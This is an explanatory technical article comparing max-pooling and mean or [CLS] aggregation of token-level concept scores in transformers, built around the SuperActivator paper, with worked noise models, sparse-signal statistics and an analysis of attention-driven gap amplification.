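# Locating concepts in transformers: the highest token activations compared with global aggregation

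## What is a concept score, and what do the two approaches do with it?

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal space that stands for something a person would recognise, such as "person", "wood" or "joy". Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, use these vectors to check whether a text or image contains a concept and to find the part that carries it. Both tasks start with many scores, one for each piece of the input, which the researcher has to turn into an answer. One approach uses the few highest scores. The other uses a summary, such as the average of all the scores or a reading taken at one position that stands for the whole input. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) makes the main recent case for the first approach, arguing that the most reliable evidence for a concept is in a small set of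 very high scores.

### Tokens, embeddings and scores

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models and many image models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in text and small patches in images. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a revised embedding for every token. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026).

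Much of the revising happens through attention, which adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to each token's embedding. In decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time, the mixture includes information only from the token itself and the tokens before it.

Some transformers also add a [CLS] token to the input, which has no content of its own and is used to collect a summary of the sequence. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, traces the convention to BERT, an early language model trained to use that position for classifying whole sequences. Decoder-only models have no such position, so researchers who want a summary often read the last token instead, because it can attend to every token before it.

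Now fix one layer, and let z be the embedding of one token there and v the concept vector. The token score is their dot product:

s = ⟨z, v⟩ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_d v_d

where d is the number of dimensions. A large positive score means that the embedding points the same way as the concept vector. The literature usually calls this number a "concept activation". It has no natural unit, so a score of 2 for "joy" and a score of 2 for "wood" need not mean the same thing.

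Attention mixes information between tokens, so a token's score can reflect the rest of the input as well as its own word or patch. The embedding at "kettle", for example, may hold a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence. Goldberg and colleagues allow for this when they sort tokens into groups. In-concept tokens are those that human annotators, or in some datasets the procedure that generated the data, marked as belonging to the concept. Out-of-concept tokens come only from inputs that lack the concept. A patch of grass next to a labelled dog therefore falls into neither group, since attention may have carried information about the dog into the patch's embedding.

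### Where concept vectors come from

The simplest way to compute v is to average the embeddings of positive examples. Difference-in-means also subtracts the average embedding of negative examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and using them to steer the models, uses difference-in-means among other methods.

A linear separator is a classifier trained to tell positive from negative embeddings with a flat boundary, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used this approach in TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which they introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Its advantage is that researchers can specify a concept after the network is trained, by collecting examples.

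Other methods find directions without using labels. K-means clustering sorts embeddings into a chosen number of groups and takes the centre of each as a candidate vector. Goldberg and colleagues use 1,000 groups for token embeddings and 50 for whole-input embeddings. They also train linear separators to recognise the members of each cluster. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild each embedding from a handful of directions in a large dictionary, and each dictionary direction is a candidate concept. The candidates have no names, so to compare them with human labels, Goldberg and colleagues match each labelled concept to the candidate that detects it best on validation data. The "unsupervised" results therefore use labels too, but only after the candidates have been found.

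How a concept direction is built may matter more than the rule for combining scores. Agarwal compared 19 ways of condensing a passage into one vector, across 17 concepts and three language models, and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive passage outscores a randomly drawn negative one. Changing how the direction was built moved AUROC by 0.15, while the gap between the best condensing rule and the common last-token default averaged 0.016. That average includes many concepts on which every rule scores well and several on which every rule scores poorly. On concepts of middling difficulty, the gap ranged from 0.042 to 0.113.

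### Detection, localisation and attribution

Detection means deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an input, and localisation means finding which tokens or patches carry it. The crudest way to localise a concept is to colour each token by its score, which gives a heatmap.

An attribution map can look like a map of token scores, but it shows how much each input token contributes to a quantity computed from the whole input. A token score, by contrast, is computed from one embedding at one layer, after attention has moved information between tokens. An attribution map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's computation depends on, whether or not it matches the region a human would outline.

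Most of the results on detection and localisation come as F1 scores. Suppose that 40 of 100 images contain a dog, and a detector flags 50 images, 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged images that really contain a dog, is 30/50 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of dog images that it flags, is 30/40 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here gives 0.67. That is less impressive than it sounds. A detector that answers "dog" every time has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.57. If only 5 images in 100 contained a dog, the same lazy detector would get about 0.10. F1 scores are comparable within a dataset and much less so between datasets. For localisation the arithmetic is the same, with tokens or patches in place of images.

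### From many scores to one

An aggregation rule reduces an input's token scores, s₁ to sₙ, to one number. The detector marks the concept as present if that number reaches a threshold τ, which researchers choose on validation data.

| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Last token | sₙ |
| [CLS] | ⟨z′, v′⟩, where z′ is the [CLS] embedding and v′ a concept vector fitted to such embeddings |

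The rules can give different results. In an invented example, the concept is "joy" and the sentence is "She laughed while the kettle boiled", with one token per word.

| Token | She | laughed | while | the | kettle | boiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Suppose validation data set the thresholds at 2.0 for the maximum and 0.5 for the mean. Each rule needs its own threshold because averages fall in a narrower range than maxima. The maximum is 2.4, so that rule detects joy. The scores add up to 1.2 and their mean is 0.2, so the mean rule doesn't detect it. The last token's score, −0.4, doesn't indicate joy either.

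The verdicts can just as easily swap. "Warm sunlight filled the quiet garden" might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The mean is now 0.6 and passes its threshold, while the maximum of 0.9 falls well short of its own. Whether the mean's verdict is wrong depends on what the annotator counts as joy. The maximum can also be wrong, since a single misplaced spike in "He bought a Joy Division record" is enough to push it over its threshold.

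Some rules fall between the two approaches. The attention pooling described in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) learns a weight for each token and classifies the weighted average. This average is a plain mean when the weights are equal, and it depends on only one token when that token has all the weight.

Two details of these formulas matter for reading the experiments. The mean of the scores equals the score of the mean embedding:

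(1/n) Σ ⟨zᵢ, v⟩ = ⟨(1/n) Σ zᵢ, v⟩

Scoring every token and then averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging the embeddings first, which is what the mean-aggregation probe in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) does. In their text experiments, Goldberg and colleagues use models that have no [CLS] token for text, so they substitute an average of the token embeddings. Their "[CLS]" and "mean" baselines for text therefore both use averaged embeddings and differ chiefly in how the concept vector was fitted, which makes them less independent than the column headings suggest.

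The maximum does not have this property. Take two tokens with embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 3) and a concept vector (1, 1). Each token scores 3, so the highest token score is 3. But "max pooling" often means taking the largest value in each coordinate separately, which here gives (3, 3) and a score of 6, higher than either token's score. Hazenoot and colleagues pool this way. So does *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detection in which a maximum over learned features beat the mean in all twelve pairings of model and dataset. This result is encouraging for maxima in general, but the study does not test the maximum of token scores.

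Which rule suits a vector also depends on how the vector was fitted. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used directions fitted at the last token to score every token, then kept the maximum. Detection got worse in all six cases, by as much as 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The paper attributes this to last-token directions transferring badly to other positions, but it did not test directions fitted across all positions, which would have been a fairer comparison. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting separate vectors for [CLS] embeddings, and they choose the layer and threshold separately for each rule.

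### Two meanings of "global"

Comparisons between "local" and "global" methods run together two choices that have little to do with each other.

One is the choice of aggregation rule, which is part of detection. Here "global" means summarizing all the tokens of a single input, such as with a mean or a [CLS] reading. The alternative is to use the highest token score.

The other concerns attribution, where a map usually explains how well the input aligns with the concept vector. That vector is global because it was built from many inputs, so it represents joy or dogs in general. The alternative is a target built from the top-scoring tokens of the one input under study. Goldberg and colleagues build this target by averaging those tokens' embeddings.

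The two choices can be combined freely. A detector that uses the maximum is local in the first sense, but every score it compares is a dot product with a global concept vector. The attribution experiments of Goldberg and colleagues explain the average cosine similarity between the target and all the token embeddings of the input, which is a global aggregation whether the target is local or global. Better detection with the maximum is therefore not evidence against global concept vectors, nor are better maps from a local target evidence against averaging over tokens.

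### An old rule and a newer claim

Tail detection declares a concept present when at least one token score reaches a high threshold τ. For any τ, this happens exactly when the largest score reaches τ, so tail detection is max pooling of token scores with a calibrated threshold. Goldberg and colleagues state this equivalence and cite earlier uses of max pooling, including AxBench. Wu and colleagues used it in AxBench because they needed to turn scores for single tokens into one score per sequence, to match their sequence-level labels.

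Goldberg and colleagues call a token whose score reaches the threshold a SuperActivator. Their new claim is that these tokens carry the reliable signal, while most other in-concept tokens score much like background. Good results from the maximum would not establish this, because the maximum could also work well if half of all in-concept tokens scored clearly above the background, in which case the top few would not be distinctive.

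To separate the two possibilities, they set the threshold through a tail fraction δ, the share of in-concept token scores above it. For example, δ = 0.05 on the authors' project site, DebugML, keeps the top 5% of in-concept scores. They then vary δ and measure F1. For most concepts, with linear separators on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, F1 is highest when δ is between 5% and 10%, and it declines as the threshold is lowered to admit more in-concept tokens. Setting δ requires labels for tokens, but their headline detection results use a threshold tuned directly for F1, which requires labels only for whole inputs.

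This supports the claim less strongly than it appears to, because taking a maximum over many tokens favours high thresholds whatever the model has done with the concept. Suppose an image has 50 in-concept patches, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold. At least one will pass in 92% of such images (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so a strict threshold reduces recall only slightly. A loose threshold makes false positives more likely, because any background patch in an image without the concept could pass it. Real patches are not independent, so the true figure will be lower than 92%, but the maximum will still favour a small δ to some extent. A stronger test is to measure how much the in-concept and out-of-concept scores overlap before the maximum is taken.

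## How does noise in token scores affect a maximum and an average?

Many tokens inside a concept score low, and some tokens outside it score high. A maximum goes wrong when a single background token scores too high. An average goes wrong when the concept's tokens are too few or too weak to raise it much, or when something unrelated slightly raises scores across the whole input. Both errors are common enough to matter, and which is more common depends on how the scores are distributed.

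### How far the scores overlap

Goldberg and colleagues compared in-concept and out-of-concept scores on OpenSurfaces, a set of images labelled with materials and surfaces such as wood, fabric and metal. At every layer, the out-of-concept scores form a roughly normal distribution centred on zero. The in-concept scores overlap heavily with this distribution in the early layers, but some rise above it in deeper layers. The researchers measured the share of in-concept scores above the 98th percentile of the out-of-concept scores. This share grows with depth and levels off in the middle layers, but even at its highest it averages only about 0.4. It is generally lower for text datasets than for image datasets.

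They conclude that most in-concept scores remain largely indistinguishable from background. The 0.4 alone doesn't establish that. If a concept raised all its tokens' scores equally and they kept the same normal spread as the background, the increase would have to be 1.8 standard deviations for 40% of them to pass the background's 98th percentile. The typical in-concept token would then be at the 96th percentile of background. One such token is weak evidence of the concept, but an average over several dozen would be strong evidence. The same 0.4 also results if 39% of in-concept tokens score far above the background and the other 61% score exactly like it. The published histograms show an uneven pattern of this kind, with a heavy right tail, and they support the conclusion better than the 0.4 does.

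Goldberg and colleagues also report that most OpenSurfaces images with a given concept have at least one token above the 98th percentile. This sounds like a reliable signal, but images without the concept would often pass the same test. An image cut into a 16-by-16 grid has 256 patches. If each had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994

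so about 99% of concept-free images would pass too. Counting only the patches that annotators labelled helps less than one might expect, because a background region of 40 independent patches would still pass 55% of the time.

Neighbouring patches tend to have similar scores, which lowers these figures. If the 256 patches formed 16 blocks and all the patches in a block had the same score, 28% of concept-free images would pass. The real rate depends on how strongly the scores are correlated, and the coverage plots don't show it because they include only images that contain the concept. Either way, a usable threshold has to be much higher than the 98th percentile of background scores. With 256 independent patches, it would have to be near the 99.98th percentile to flag no more than 5% of concept-free images. The thresholds that work best for detection are stricter than the 98th percentile, since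 they typically admit only 5–10% of in-concept scores.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from concepts that tend to occur together. In one of Goldberg and colleagues' examples, a dog is reflected in a car mirror, and the heatmaps for "animal" and "person" both give high scores to the dog, although no person is in the picture. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. Under their strict definition, a vector for "striped" is entangled with "red" if every image containing red scores higher along it than every image without red. Real vectors can cause problems without meeting this definition. In a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, the researchers found that entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable.

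A single unit of a network can also respond to several unrelated things. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the neurons that appeared in any list appeared in all four. In a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features, the figure was about 18%. These figures probably overstate how many neurons represent several parts of speech, because a neuron that is highly active on all text would make every list without representing any of them. The researchers therefore also measured how far each neuron's activations differ between concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.34 in the original model to 0.54 in the autoencoder. Both measurements concern single neurons, whereas a concept vector combines many, so it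 can be cleaner than any one of them, but this isn't guaranteed.

Attention also adds noise, since a patch on the edge of a wooden table may carry as much information about a plate on the table as about the wood. It also spreads information about the concept to background tokens. Goldberg and colleagues leave out the background tokens of inputs that contain the concept, so their distributions can't show how much the concept raises the scores of those tokens, which matters a good deal for averages.

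The vector itself is also uncertain, because it depends on the examples that researchers happened to choose. Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the negative examples can substantially change what a vector means. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) includes a test of how quickly the uncertainty falls as examples are added. It uses a relative of concept vectors that separates positive from negative examples with a curved boundary, and it measures a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept bears on a class of film reviews. The variance of that score across repeated runs fitted the curve

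f(N) = a/N + b

where N is the number of examples in each set. At one layer of BERT, a was 0.235 and b was 0.0368. With 100 examples the first term is down to 0.002, while the second has not moved, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19. At an earlier layer b was only 0.004. Collecting more examples therefore helps, but at some layers most of the instability remains.

A vector can also encode where the concept appears in the examples used to build it. Nicolson and colleagues showed that a vector built from images with stripes on the left can come to represent stripes on the left, and would then score the same stripes lower on the right. Goldberg and colleagues looked for a similar effect by plotting where SuperActivators fall in their test inputs. They found a concentration near the start in two text datasets, but it largely disappeared when they divided each position by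 the length of the text.

Some of the apparent noise in token scores comes from coarse labels. In the version of GoEmotions that Goldberg and colleagues built, each label covers a whole emotional comment, which they placed among neutral sentences written by GPT-4o. One comment labelled "gratitude" begins with "I didn't know that" before saying thank you. Every token in the comment counts as in-concept, so a low score on "didn't" adds to the measured overlap even though the low score is correct. Image labels are much more precise because their masks follow the outlines of objects. This difference may be part of the reason that text shows weaker separation, but nobody has tested it by relabelling the same texts word by word.

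### A few strong tokens and many weak ones

In a simple model, an input without the concept has n = 256 tokens whose scores are independent noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the concept is present, it raises the scores of k tokens by μ.

The detector flags an input if its maximum token score exceeds a threshold of 3.9. A single background score exceeds 3.9 with probability 0.000048, so the chance that at least one of 256 does is 1 − (1 − 0.000048)²⁵⁶, or about 1.2%. This is the false-alarm rate, the share of concept-free inputs that the detector flags.

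For the mean, the relevant quantity is how far the concept moves it compared with how much it varies by chance. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, here 0.0625. Raising k scores by μ moves the average by kμ/n. Dividing one by the other gives the separation in standard deviations:

(kμ/n) ÷ (1/√n) = kμ/√n

To match the maximum's false-alarm rate, the mean's threshold has to be 2.25 standard deviations above zero. The mean then detects the concept with probability Φ(kμ/√n − 2.25), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

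Suppose first that the concept raises the scores of 5 tokens by 4. Each of these scores exceeds 3.9 with probability 0.54, and all five fall short with probability 0.46⁵, or about 2%, so the maximum detects about 98% of such inputs. The separation of the mean is 5 × 4 / 16 = 1.25, so the mean detects only Φ(1.25 − 2.25), or 16%, of them.

Suppose the concept raises 128 tokens by 0.5. The separation of the mean is 128 × 0.5 / 16 = 4, so the mean detects the concept with probability Φ(1.75), or 96%. For the maximum to detect it, a raised token has to score 3.4 standard deviations above its own average, which has a probability of 0.00034 for each token. Even with 128 such tokens and a small contribution from the others, the maximum detects the concept only about 5% of the time.

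A maximum therefore works better than a mean when a concept strongly raises a few of the input's tokens, and worse when it weakly raises many of them. A few tokens can still be the whole concept. The 5 raised tokens could be all the patches of a small dog, each scoring well above the background, and the maximum can then easily beat the mean even though all of the dog's tokens are reliable.

Unlike the maximum, the mean can also measure how much of an input concerns the concept, because its expected value rises in proportion to k. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this on artificial paragraphs of ten sentences, some of them about an environmental, social or governance topic. They calculated the rank correlation between each paragraph's score and its number of on-topic sentences, which would be 1 if the scores put the paragraphs in perfect order. With mean pooling, the correlations ranged from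 0.82 to 0.93 across models and topics, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever kind of pooling had classified single sentences best. The best kind of pooling for detecting a topic can therefore be worse than the mean for measuring how much of a text concerns it.

### The same problem in statistics and machine learning

Statisticians call this problem sparse signal detection, which means testing whether a few of many measurements have shifted when most are pure noise. A test based on the sum works when the number of shifted measurements, k, is well above √n, because kμ/√n can then be large even if the shift μ is small. For 256 tokens √n is 16, so the example with 128 raised tokens is far above it and the example with 5 is below it. A test based on the maximum needs shifts comparable to the largest value noise alone would produce, roughly √(2 ln n), or 3.3 for 256 tokens.

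In 2004 the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin analysed a test called higher criticism, following an idea of John Tukey's. It looks at many thresholds in turn. At each threshold t it compares N(t), the number of scores above t, with the number that noise would produce:

HC = max over t of [N(t) − n·p(t)] / √(n·p(t)·(1 − p(t)))

where p(t) is the chance that one background score exceeds t. The largest excess, measured in standard deviations, is the test result. Donoho and Jin proved that with normal noise and very large n, higher criticism can detect any sparse signal that is detectable at all. The maximum matches it only when the shifted scores number fewer than about the fourth root of n. Taken at face value for 256 tokens, that leaves a gap between 4 and 16 raised tokens, in which some signals are too weak for the maximum although a better test could find them.

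Counting high tokens can add information, as the OpenSurfaces figures illustrate. Suppose an object covers 40 of an image's 256 patches, and 40% of the object's patches exceed the 98th percentile, which is the average at the best depth. The object then contributes 16 high tokens and the rest of the image about 4, for a total of 20. A concept-free image would have 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 if patches were independent. At this threshold, finding at least one high token is almost no evidence of the concept, while a count of 20 is nearly 7 standard deviations above the concept-free average. Real patches are correlated, so the count varies more than that, but researchers could calibrate it on concept-free images.

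Detecting a concept from token scores is closely related to multiple-instance learning, a machine learning problem in which bags of items have labels but the individual items do not. Thomas Dietterich and colleagues formulated it in 1997 for predicting drug activity. A molecule can take many shapes and is active if at least one of them fits the target, so its label depends on its best-fitting shape. Taking the maximum over token scores similarly assumes that one token can be enough to show that a concept is present. This is plausible for "dog", since one patch showing a dog means the image contains a dog. It is less obviously right for "formal tone", which may not be present in any single word.

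The maximum also makes training harder. If researchers fit a concept vector through it using only labels for whole inputs, only the highest-scoring token in each input affects how the vector is adjusted. An early mistake about which token matters can then reinforce itself. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this by fitting their supervised vectors to labelled tokens before taking any maximum.

### Longer inputs

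Noise is more likely to produce at least one high score in a longer input. At 8,000 tokens, keeping the threshold at 3.9 raises the maximum's false-alarm rate from 1.2% to about 32%. Bringing the rate back to 1.2% requires a threshold of about 4.67, which fewer genuine signals reach. The table compares the maximum and the average, with both thresholds adjusted to give 1.2% false alarms at each length.

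| Tokens in the input | Tokens raised | Size of the increase | Found by the maximum | Found by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5 | 4 | 98% | 16% |
| 8,000 | 5 | 4 | 77% | 2% |
| 256 | 128 | 0.5 | 5% | 96% |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 7% | over 99% |

When a concept is confined to a short passage, a longer document makes it harder to detect with either rule, but the effect is far larger for the mean. The threshold for the maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n, whereas the mean's separation relative to the noise shrinks as 1/√n. If the concept fills a fixed proportion of the input, that separation instead grows with √n, so the mean becomes more reliable as the document gets longer. Long inputs therefore favour the maximum only when the concept doesn't grow with the text.

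Adjusting the threshold is easy if all inputs have the same length, but texts rarely do. With a fixed threshold of 3.9, the maximum gives false alarms on 0.2% of 50-token texts and 32% of 8,000-token texts. A fixed threshold on the mean gives more false alarms on short texts, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. A threshold that gives 1.2% false alarms at 256 tokens gives 16% at 50 tokens and almost none at 8,000. Goldberg and colleagues use one threshold per concept regardless of length, and a few of their El Capitan reviews and GoEmotions texts are much longer than the rest. Either rule would probably improve if its threshold depended on length.

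### Noise that tokens share, and rare spikes

The model so far assumes that noise is independent across tokens, which makes the mean look more reliable than it is. Averaging cancels errors that are positive on some tokens and negative on others, but it leaves errors that all tokens share. Several causes of noise produce shared errors. If "food" is entangled with "kitchen", a picture of an empty kitchen may score slightly high for food on every patch. An error in the vector can also raise or lower all of an input's token scores together, since it affects them through whatever the token embeddings have in common.

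Suppose that the correlation between any two tokens' scores is ρ. The variance of the mean is then

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

which approaches ρ as n grows, however long the input. With n = 256 and a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation of the mean rises from 0.0625 to 0.23. In the example with 128 weakly raised tokens, the mean now finds 12% of the inputs, down from 96%. The same correlation barely affects the maximum in the example with 5 strong tokens, where it still finds about 97%. When a mean performs badly on real data, the concept may be spread over plenty of tokens and still be hidden by shared noise.

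Attention can also help the mean by spreading the concept beyond the tokens that carry it. In the example where 5 tokens are raised by 4, if attention also raises each of the other 251 by 0.2, the separation of the mean goes from 1.25 to 4.4. An increase of 0.2 would be hard to see on a heatmap, but with independent noise the mean now finds 98% of the inputs, as many as the maximum does. Whether a mean works in practice therefore depends partly on small increases in the scores of surrounding tokens, which Goldberg and colleagues leave out of their distributions.

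The maximum has a different weakness, its sensitivity to the extreme tail of the background scores. The normal model predicts that about 1 background token in 20,000 will exceed a threshold of 3.9. So few tokens are involved that a histogram can look normal even when the tail breaks this assumption. If 1 background token in 1,000 spuriously scored above the threshold, like "Joy" in the name of a band, 23% of concept-free inputs with 256 tokens would trigger a false alarm. By contrast, a single stray score of 5 moves the mean of such an input by 0.02, less than a third of its standard deviation. Researchers therefore have to set the maximum's threshold from the highest scores of real concept-free inputs rather than from the average and spread of background tokens, which would be much less safe. Goldberg and colleagues do this in effect when they tune the threshold on the maxima of whole validation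 inputs.

### Rules between the maximum and the mean

A rule can also combine several token scores, rather than using only one or all of them. Goldberg and colleagues compare the maximum with the mean, a [CLS] reading, the last token, a random token and a direct question to the model, but they don't test a rule of this kind. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether using only the highest score is best or just better than averaging all the scores.

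The table applies some of these rules to the two invented sentences about joy from the previous section. "She laughed while the kettle boiled" has one high token score, and "Warm sunlight filled the quiet garden" has six moderate ones. Scores in the table can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Formula | "She laughed…" | "Warm sunlight…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max sᵢ | 2.40 | 0.90 |
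| Softmax-weighted mean, β = 1 | Σ sᵢ exp(βsᵢ) / Σ exp(βsᵢ) | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 1 | (1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(βsᵢ)] | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Top-3 mean | average of the three highest scores | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of 3 | highest average of three neighbours | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sᵢ | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The top-k mean averages the k highest scores, where the researcher now chooses k. With k = 1 it is the maximum, and with k = n it is the mean. A larger k makes the rule less sensitive to a single spike, because the spike is averaged with other scores, but it also makes a concept carried by a single word harder to detect. With k = 2, the laughing sentence would still score higher, at 1.25 against 0.85, so a small change in k can reverse the order of two inputs.

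Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the same compromise. It turns every score into an exponential, averages the exponentials and converts the result back with a logarithm. As the sharpness parameter β approaches 0, the result approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the maximum. Every token has some influence on the result, which makes training easier than with a maximum. Token scores have no natural unit, so a β that suits one concept may be far too sharp for another unless researchers first put the scores on a common scale. Some versions also omit the division by the number of tokens, which makes the result grow with input length. With β = 1, an input whose tokens all score 0 would then get 5.5 at 256 tokens and 9.0 at 8,000.

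Softmax weighting produces a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more, and β again controls how much more. Learned attention pooling gets its weights from a separate vector instead:

w_i = exp(⟨q, zᵢ⟩) / Σⱼ exp(⟨q, zⱼ⟩), and score = Σ wᵢ⟨zᵢ, v⟩

This rule learns q, which determines how much attention a token gets, separately from v, which determines what the token contributes. It can therefore learn to ignore a type of token that often produces false spikes, such as capitalised names, whereas a rule based only on the scores cannot. However, it needs enough labelled inputs to learn q, and it may learn a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere.

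The maximum of rolling means is the only rule in the table that uses the order of the tokens. It averages the scores in every short window of consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. This suits concepts that occupy a continuous passage. Suppose a concept raises the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens out of 256 by 1.25 each, with independent noise as before. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the maximum detects about 7% of such inputs and the mean detects 16%. In the window that covers those 16 tokens, the separation is 1.25 × √16 = 5 standard deviations. There are 241 possible windows, so a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1.2%, and the rolling rule detects at least 86% of the inputs.

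That result depends on the window being about the right length. If the same 16 tokens were scattered through the text, most windows would contain only one or two of them and the advantage would disappear. For images, the equivalent is a square block of patches, which fits a compact object better than a thin one. Researchers can try several window sizes and keep the best result, but each extra size makes a high value from noise more likely, so the threshold has to rise again.

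## Why would a transformer concentrate a concept in a few tokens?

The maximum token score is a better measure of a concept than the mean when the concept raises a few tokens' scores a lot rather than many tokens' scores a little. Goldberg and colleagues propose that concepts concentrate in a few tokens because attention enlarges small differences between token scores from one layer to the next, especially among the highest scores. They prove this amplification for a simplified attention head and then look for similar heads in real models.

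### A head that reads and writes one concept

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. To update token i, each head weights token j by comparing a "query" computed from token i's embedding with a "key" computed from token j's. It then adds the weighted sum of transformed embeddings to token i's embedding.

Goldberg and colleagues study a head in which both steps depend on one concept direction v. The comparison between tokens i and j comes to γ s_i s_j, so two tokens with high scores give each other a lot of weight. What the head adds to token i also points along v. The token's new score is

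s_i′ = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j, where α_ij = exp(γ s_i s_j) / Σ_k exp(γ s_i s_k)

Here γ > 0 is how strongly the concept steers attention, and λ > 0 is how strongly the head writes the concept back into the embeddings. The formula includes the old score s_i because transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's output to the existing embedding instead of replacing it.

The sum in this formula is the softmax-weighted mean from the earlier table of aggregation rules, with its sharpness β set to γ s_i. A token that scores 0 therefore receives the plain mean of all the scores. A token with a high score receives a value closer to the maximum, and one with a very negative score receives a value closer to the minimum.

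### One step by hand

Suppose λ = γ = 0.5 and the input has ten tokens, eight scoring 0, one scoring 1 and one scoring 2.

Each of the eight low tokens gives every token the same weight. The mean of the ten scores is 0.3, so each low token's new score is half of that, 0.15.

The token with a score of 1 gives a weight of 1 to each low token, e^0.5 = 1.65 to itself and e^1 = 2.72 to the top token. The weights add up to 12.37, so the weighted mean is (1.65 × 1 + 2.72 × 2) / 12.37 = 0.573. The token's new score is 1 + 0.5 × 0.573 = 1.286.

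For the token with a score of 2, the weights are 1 for each low token, e^1 = 2.72 for the middle token and e^2 = 7.39 for the token itself. The weighted mean is 0.966, and the new score is 2.483.

The gap between the low tokens and the middle token has grown from 1 to 1.136, and the gap between the middle token and the top token has grown from 1 to 1.197. About 84% of the top token's gain comes from its attention to itself. The ratio of the middle score to the top score has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.52, which is the first sign of an opposite tendency that takes over later.

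### Why every gap grows

Let f(t) be the softmax-weighted mean with sharpness t. A token with score s then moves to T(s) = s + λ f(γs). The same function T applies to every token in the input, so its slope determines what happens to the gaps. Differentiating f gives the weighted mean of the squared scores minus the square of their weighted mean, which is a variance:

f′(t) = Σ_j α_j s_j² − (Σ_j α_j s_j)² = Var_α(s)

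T′(s) = 1 + λγ Var_α(s)

The subscript α means that each token counts in proportion to the attention it receives. Unless all the scores are equal, the variance is positive and the slope is greater than 1, so any two tokens with different scores move apart:

new gap = (1 + λγV̄) × old gap

where V̄ is the average of the variance over the interval between the two scores. This is the gap-amplification theorem. It also implies that tokens never change places in the ranking. In the example, the attention-weighted variance is 0.41 for a token at 0, 0.68 for a token at 1 and 0.85 for a token at 2. Its averages over the two gaps are 0.55 and 0.79, and multiplying these by λγ = 0.25 gives the increases of 13.6% and 19.7%.

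Growing gaps make a concept easier to detect only if the gaps near the top grow faster than the rest. If a head multiplied every score by 1.2, the gap between a dog and the grass would grow by 20%, but so would the differences among patches of grass, and a threshold 20% higher would classify every patch as before. Goldberg and colleagues also normalise and centre the embeddings at each layer before scoring them, so a uniform stretch would hardly show in their histograms.

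### Why the highest scores pull away

Differentiating T again shows when this happens:

T″(s) = λγ² × Σ_j α_j (s_j − f(γs))³

The sum is the third central moment of the attention-weighted scores, which Goldberg and colleagues call their skew. It is positive when the scores have a longer tail above their mean than below it. When the sum is positive, the slope of T increases with s, so gaps between high scores grow faster than gaps between low ones (the tail-asymmetry theorem).

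Consider a long input whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ². In that case f(t) = m + σ²t, and

T(s) = (1 + λγσ²)s + λm

This is a straight line, so the head stretches and shifts the distribution without giving it a heavy tail. The theory therefore offers a reason why the out-of-concept scores, which look roughly normal at every layer, don't develop one, and this counts in its favour.

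The theory needs some positive skew to start from, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain where it comes from. DebugML describes the in-concept scores in early layers as having "a slight positive shift or skew". Even a shift might be enough. Suppose the concept raises a share p of an input's tokens by μ and the noise is symmetric. For a token that scores 0 and so weights all the others equally, the third central moment is

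p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)μ³

which is positive if the concept covers less than half of the input. A small dog could then start the process simply by scoring higher than its surroundings. When the concept covers more than half, the sign reverses and the gaps near the bottom grow faster. If this is right, the upper tail should be weaker for concepts that fill most of an image, such as a sky. Researchers could check that with the existing labels.

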